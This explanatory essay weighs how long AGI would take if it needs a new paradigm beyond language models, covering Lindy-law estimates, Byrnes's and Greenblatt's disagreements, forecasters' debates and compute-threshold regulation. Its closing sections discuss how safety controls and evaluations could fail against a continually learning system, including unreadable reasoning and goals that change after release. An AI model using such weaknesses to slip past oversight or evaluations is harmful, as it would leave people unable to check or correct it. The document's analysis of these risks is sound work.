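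The score also depends on what counts as a shift. Alexander noticed one break in the trends since Cotra's report, when reasoning models appeared in 2024, and thought it too small to be what Yudkowsky had in mind. A stricter reader could count reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a new paradigm, which would give Yudkowsky more credit. One of Alexander's readers suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's conclusion, and that if her figure for algorithms had been higher, she would have changed another figure to compensate. Alexander came to doubt this because the study she relied on was the only one of its kind he knew of at the time.

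Correcting one figure was enough to fix Cotra's forecast because the method of building AI had stayed roughly the same. If AGI instead comes from a system like the one Byrnes describes, which starts with random weights and learns on a single gaming GPU, forecasters could not have predicted the date from any rate of algorithmic progress measured on language models.

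## If AGI needs a new paradigm, how long would it take, and what would follow?

If AGI needs a new paradigm, when it arrives depends on how big a change it needs and how often changes of that size occur. People who think language models can't become AGI often conclude that AGI is far away and that nobody needs to worry about it yet. In a May 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts their premise for the sake of argument but disputes that conclusion.

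### Alexander's family tree

Alexander describes the history of AI as an evolutionary tree. Neural networks appeared in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. Claude shares a recent ancestor with every other chatbot, but only a very distant one with most other descendants of the 1967 networks. The date of AGI depends on where its branch splits from the one that led to language models. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. Well-known sceptics usually say the field went wrong with the transformer. AGI would then need an advance about as large as the transformer, or at worst about as large as deep learning.

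Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the next advance of that size should take about nine more years, and one the size of deep learning should take about 16.

The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the gap between one advance and the next. Suppose the whole gap is T years and a fraction u of it has passed, where u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The latest advance is then a = uT years old, and the remaining wait is T − a, or a/u − a. The wait is longer than t years whenever u is less than a/(a + t), so

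P(wait longer than t) = a / (a + t)

(Strictly, this also requires having no idea beforehand how long such gaps last, so that the age gives no clue about u.)

Setting t equal to a gives one half, so the median wait for an advance as large as the transformer is nine years. The chance that the next advance has arrived reaches 25% when t/(a + t) = 1/4, or t = a/3, which is 3 years for an advance as large as the transformer and 5.3 years for one as large as deep learning. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to suffice also think AGI will take about that long, so the need for a new paradigm is no reason to put off thinking about AGI.

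The same formula allows for very long waits. It gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, and the same chance that the next advance the size of deep learning takes more than 48. The probability of longer waits falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite. Alexander's argument is therefore a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that AGI is far away, but it can't show that AGI is near.

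### Which advance to count from

The answer changes a great deal with the choice of starting point.

| Latest comparable advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 4.7 years | 14 years | 42 years |
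| Deep learning, 2010 (Alexander's date) | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Widespread backpropagation, 1986 | 40 years | 13 years | 40 years | 120 years |

Moving the start of deep learning from 2010 to 2012 hardly changes the estimated wait. It depends far more on what counts as a comparable advance, which the formula doesn't determine. The 2017 essay *Strong AI isn't here yet* called for an advance as important as backpropagation, which makes the wait more than four times as long as Alexander's figure for the transformer.

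Any such list also leaves out advances that haven't proved themselves yet. Few people in 2018 would have included the transformer. A Lindy estimate made that year would have started from deep learning, then eight years old, and given a 25% chance of a comparable advance within 2.7 years, even though the transformer already existed.

Alexander considers the Lindy figures an upper bound because, although later advances may be harder to find, the field keeps gaining researchers, and AI will increasingly help them. But he also claims that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. If he is right about that, most of the added researchers aren't looking for a new paradigm, and their numbers are a weaker reason to expect one soon.

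### From discovery to AGI

The Lindy estimate covers only the discovery of a new paradigm, and putting a discovery to use takes more time. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander expects a shorter delay next time, because companies spent most of those years scaling up and now have the computing power. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes adds that the field also had to train a large pool of machine learning and hardware experts.

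Some of the delay could still recur. Genewein and colleagues mention spiking neurons and analog computing as possible new paradigms, and the chips in today's data centers might be of little use for either. A system that learns by working in the world might need years of experience that nobody can buy in advance. Researchers also have to convince someone to pay for a large test. A two-year delay would move the date by which Alexander's formula gives a 25% chance from 2029 to 2031, and a five-year delay would move it to 2034.

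Alexander also argues that a change of method might hardly affect the overall rate of progress. If language models stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried proposals they already had. Scaling would then continue from where it had left off. The best forecast would therefore come from extrapolating the progress of language models, even if something else eventually replaced them. Genewein and colleagues also expect paradigm shifts to come mainly when the current method reaches its ceiling, but they consider such shifts almost impossible to predict. They discuss them as a route from AGI to superintelligence. To reach AGI, they expect developers to need some of the improvements already under way, such as continual learning.

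A delay of just a few months is plausible only if one of the proposed alternatives to language models already nearly works. Companies can test many ideas at once, but these alternatives have so far produced mostly game-playing programs and small robot controllers. The history of neural networks suggests the delay could be much longer, since 26 years passed between the popularization of backpropagation and AlexNet.

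### Byrnes's slow search and sudden arrival

Byrnes expects a long search followed by very fast progress. In June 2025 he guessed the next paradigm would probably arrive between 2030 and 2050, but stressed that nobody knows. He doubted it would take less than five years, given how far researchers had got, but he wouldn't rule out 2030 because language models had developed so fast since 2018.

Byrnes thinks that once the new kind of AI does something impressive that language models can't, superintelligence will take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research (30 person-years is two years' work for fifteen people). He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. He thinks the new paradigm will go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years or less, and wouldn't be surprised if it did so in a single training run.

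He makes an equally extreme estimate of computation, that training would take a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, could do that in about 23 days. This roughly fits his prediction that training will take a couple of weeks, and a small company could afford ten such chips.

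Byrnes reasons that when a system starts from random weights, as AlphaZero did, nearly all the difficulty comes before it can do anything useful. Its developers can then give it more neurons, run it faster, copy it, and search about 100,000 neuroscience papers for any remaining tricks.

In the comments, Greenblatt puts numbers on his reply that early versions of a new method are usually weak and expensive. He places a skilled Go player 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it. He estimates that ten times the computation improved AlphaZero by 2 to 4 standard deviations, so closing the gap of 5.5 standard deviations would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI that has reached the level of top humans more generally, he expects each tenfold increase to add only 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, closing the same gap would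 take about 4.6 tenfold increases (5.5/1.2).

How long this takes depends on the size of the first system. If developers train it on ten chips, 300 times as much computation means 3,000 chips, which a large company could assign to it that week. But if the first system already fills the company's largest data center, the company has to wait for better hardware and algorithms. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 30- to 300-fold increase takes 1.5 to 2.5 years, and 4.6 tenfold increases take more than four and a half years. Much of the disagreement about speed therefore comes from the disagreement about computation, where the history of Go supports Greenblatt's view.

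Another commenter objects that evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which had to be useful. If the brain depends on 20 innovations, researchers who found only some of them might have an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or one no more capable than an unskilled worker. Someone else answers that copying a finished machine differs from evolving it. The steam engine developed from simpler engines, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing moves until the last piece is in place.

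Byrnes answers that a partial system wouldn't count as impressive, because language models would already do whatever it could do. This makes his claim easier to defend, but also narrower. It allows for years of gradual improvement in which the new method is still worse than language models, and that period gets longer as language models improve.

One commenter in the same discussion took a middle view, giving AGI about a 20% chance within ten years even if the current wave of progress stalls, mainly because experiments on the scale of a human brain are becoming cheap. On one rough estimate, a brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. In mid-2025 that much computation cost about $200,000, and the commenter expected it to cost $30,000 five years later. Another commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, given how long neuroscientists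 have studied the brain without finding its learning algorithm.

### Several missing ideas

Alexander's estimate assumes that one advance will be enough. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with fellow safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably needs several new ideas, which computers alone don't provide. He sees no strong evidence that researchers have most of these ideas, and concludes that forecasters should spread their probability of AGI's arrival over a long period. He gives less than a 4% chance that the kind of work AI companies were doing would produce AGI by 2030.

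The date depends heavily on how many ideas are missing. If important ideas arrive at random, on average once every nine years, the chance of at least one in the next four and a half years is 39%, of at least two 9%, and of at least three 1.4%. Ideas may come faster, or several groups may find them in parallel, but anyone who thinks AGI needs three advances as large as the transformer has much less reason to accept Alexander's 25%.

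Benson-Tilsen also warns against extrapolating from language models, since their success partly shows that many tasks require less general intelligence than people had believed. He compares such extrapolation to seeing carriages go from one horse to two, four and then eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become powerful enough to move enormous loads, but only after people invented several other technologies.

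Demski began the debate with about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving AI by around 2030, relying heavily on the companies' ability to change course, as they had with human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. But at one such change every two years, people would produce only one or two more before AI started to contribute much to research. Either those changes would have to be enough, or scaling alone would have to work before the money ran out, which he expected around 2028. He therefore lowered his estimate to about 30%. Most of that 30% depends on new ideas, because he gave superintelligence at most a 10% chance by mid-2030 if the only change was a 568-fold increase in the computation used in the largest training runs.

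Some of this is out of date. Demski complained that models' proofs of new theorems usually hid a basic logical error, which is no longer a fair description. AI has also begun to speed up research at Anthropic, though Benson-Tilsen had already questioned whether such a speedup would matter, asking, "If you work on not-the-thing 3x faster, so what?" He also predicted that over the next few years language models probably wouldn't invent many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find interesting, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. The proofs of 2026 don't clearly contradict either prediction.

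Benson-Tilsen was puzzled that Demski's yearly odds of AGI fell so sharply after 2030. He didn't see why the chances should drop in one particular year if language models might need a little more work, or a moderate amount. Demski replied that spending on computation can't keep growing at its current rate beyond about 2030 without something extreme happening, so progress would slow even if the method was sound. He added that each year without AGI is some evidence against the method.

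### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

The forecasts of Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, imply a similar decline in the yearly chance. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. If we treat these as the same event, which they aren't quite, the yearly chance is about 10% until 2029 and about 4% from then until 2040.

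Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and expects the resulting acceleration to remove many current limitations, such as the need for so much data. If he is right, the need for a new method would cause little delay, because AI would find it. Erdil doubts that better AI can keep speeding up AI research for long unless computing power and outside data also grow.

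Kokotajlo and Erdil used to be much further apart. In *AI Timelines* (2023), a discussion that also included Ajeya Cotra, Kokotajlo's median for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. In a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Erdil still expected the full automation of remote work to take about 30 years. Over three years of new evidence, his date has therefore moved about 23 years earlier, from about 2063 to 2055 and then to 2040, although the targets differ slightly. Kokotajlo's forecast date of 2027 hasn't arrived yet.

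### Combining the possibilities

A forecaster doesn't have to decide whether language models will be enough. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they will, including with improvements. If they are enough, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If they aren't, it still has a 25% chance, because someone may find a new paradigm in time. The total is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40

The numbers are only illustrative, and 25% is somewhat generous. This figure is based on the assumptions that one advance about as big as the transformer is enough and that developers can turn it into AGI within a year or two. The table shows the total under other assumptions, with the 50% held fixed.

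| Chance that language models suffice | Total if a new paradigm has a 25% chance by 2030 | Total if it has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 46% |
| 60% | 40% | 32% |
| 20% | 30% | 14% |

How long a new paradigm would take hardly matters to someone who is fairly sure that language models will suffice, but it matters a lot to a sceptic. The sceptic's overall estimate roughly doubles depending on whether they accept Alexander's view or Benson-Tilsen's. To justify a low estimate, a sceptic therefore needs a reason to think that the alternative will be slow, as well as doubts about language models.

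If 2030 ends without AGI, the forecaster should lower the probability that language models suffice from 60% to 50%. Either language models suffice but need longer (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), or they don't suffice and no new paradigm arrived in time (0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3). These two explanations were equally likely beforehand, so each now has a probability of 50%.

That is a small change, because the forecaster never thought AGI was very likely by 2030. Somebody who had given AGI a 90% chance by 2030 if language models suffice would have to change their mind much more. For them, the same calculation puts the probability that language models suffice at 0.06/(0.06 + 0.30), or about 17%, if AGI has not arrived by then. This is why Demski's confidence would fall so quickly, and why people with very short timelines have the most to learn from the next few years.

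The calculation treats the two cases as separate, but language models that fall short of AGI could still help people find the new paradigm. That would raise the 25% and make it harder to tell afterwards which case had occurred.

### Rules based on training computation

Training computation appeals to regulators because they can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do, and because until now only a few rich companies have had enough of it to train the best models. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10²⁶.

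The AGI Byrnes describes would take 2 × 10²² operations, 500 times fewer than the EU figure. Even the 3 × 10²³ operations of a human lifetime are about 33 times fewer than the EU figure. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and groups around the world to be able to train one once the method is known, so knowing what every large data center was running would help governments only slightly. He has even less hope of restricting the small-scale research that leads to such a system. He notes that when the US restricted exports of an algorithm, the algorithm spread anyway and courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional.

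He also worries that campaigns against language models could backfire. Researchers looking for a more powerful replacement can present themselves as allies because they don't like language models either, and they often describe their work in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability" and "robustness".

If Greenblatt is right, the rules would work for a while, because the first dangerous system of the new kind would need a huge cluster, and regulators would see it. But if that system took 10²⁶ operations and better algorithms then cut the requirement threefold each year, an equally capable system would drop below the EU threshold after about two years and reach Byrnes's figure in just under eight. Those years would be valuable if governments used them to prepare for when the threshold stopped working. A milder version of this problem already exists with language models, since Anthropic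 trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Rules could instead depend on what a system can do. Such rules would hold up better if the method changed, but they rely on tests, and Byrnes points out that a system that never stops learning is hard to test. It might fail to understand something during an evaluation and work it out a week later.

### Safety methods and human text

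A new paradigm could complicate safety work as well as regulation. Developers can test a language model before release and be fairly sure that its weights won't change afterwards. They can also read its written reasoning, although this is an imperfect guide to how it reached an answer. A brain-like learner might produce no such text, and its abilities and goals could change while it is in use. It would be easier to carry over methods that don't depend on how a system works inside, such as isolating it from the internet, limiting its permissions and checking its actions.

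Many safety researchers hope to have AI do much of the safety research. Byrnes doubts this would work with the new kind of AI, because by the time it could help, turning it into superintelligence would be easier than the safety research. He also expects developers to reach superintelligence before they release anything, so nobody would have learned from the failures of weaker versions. If he is right, people have to develop the safety methods and test procedures while the new paradigm still looks unimportant. He thinks it matters little here whether AGI is 5 or 25 years away, since people routinely plan that far ahead for infrastructure and retirement. On Greenblatt's view, researchers would have weaker systems to study for a year or more, and language models could do some of the safety research.

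Adam Marblestone thinks the current paradigm may be unusually safe. He told Transformer that a model trained on a huge sample of human writing picks up something close to ordinary human values, which developers can adjust to make it honest and helpful. A system that learns entirely from its own experience has no such starting point, and Marblestone says one based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous". He suggests the world may have "dodged a bullet" when companies commercialized language models first.

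This is plausible, though people also write about cheating and revenge, and a model that can imitate a kind person can imitate a cruel one. Byrnes agrees that brain-like AGI would be more dangerous than language models, but he sees one advantage in researchers being able to study brains now. He adds that such systems would have a much stronger claim to consciousness and moral status than language models have, because they would work on the same principles as human brains. Their developers might then have obligations to them as well as a need to control them.

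Marblestone's argument also applies less and less to language models themselves. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often consist of artificial reinforcement learning tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much computation as general pretraining, or more. If a model's good behavior comes mainly from human text, developers could gradually lose that advantage without leaving the current paradigm.
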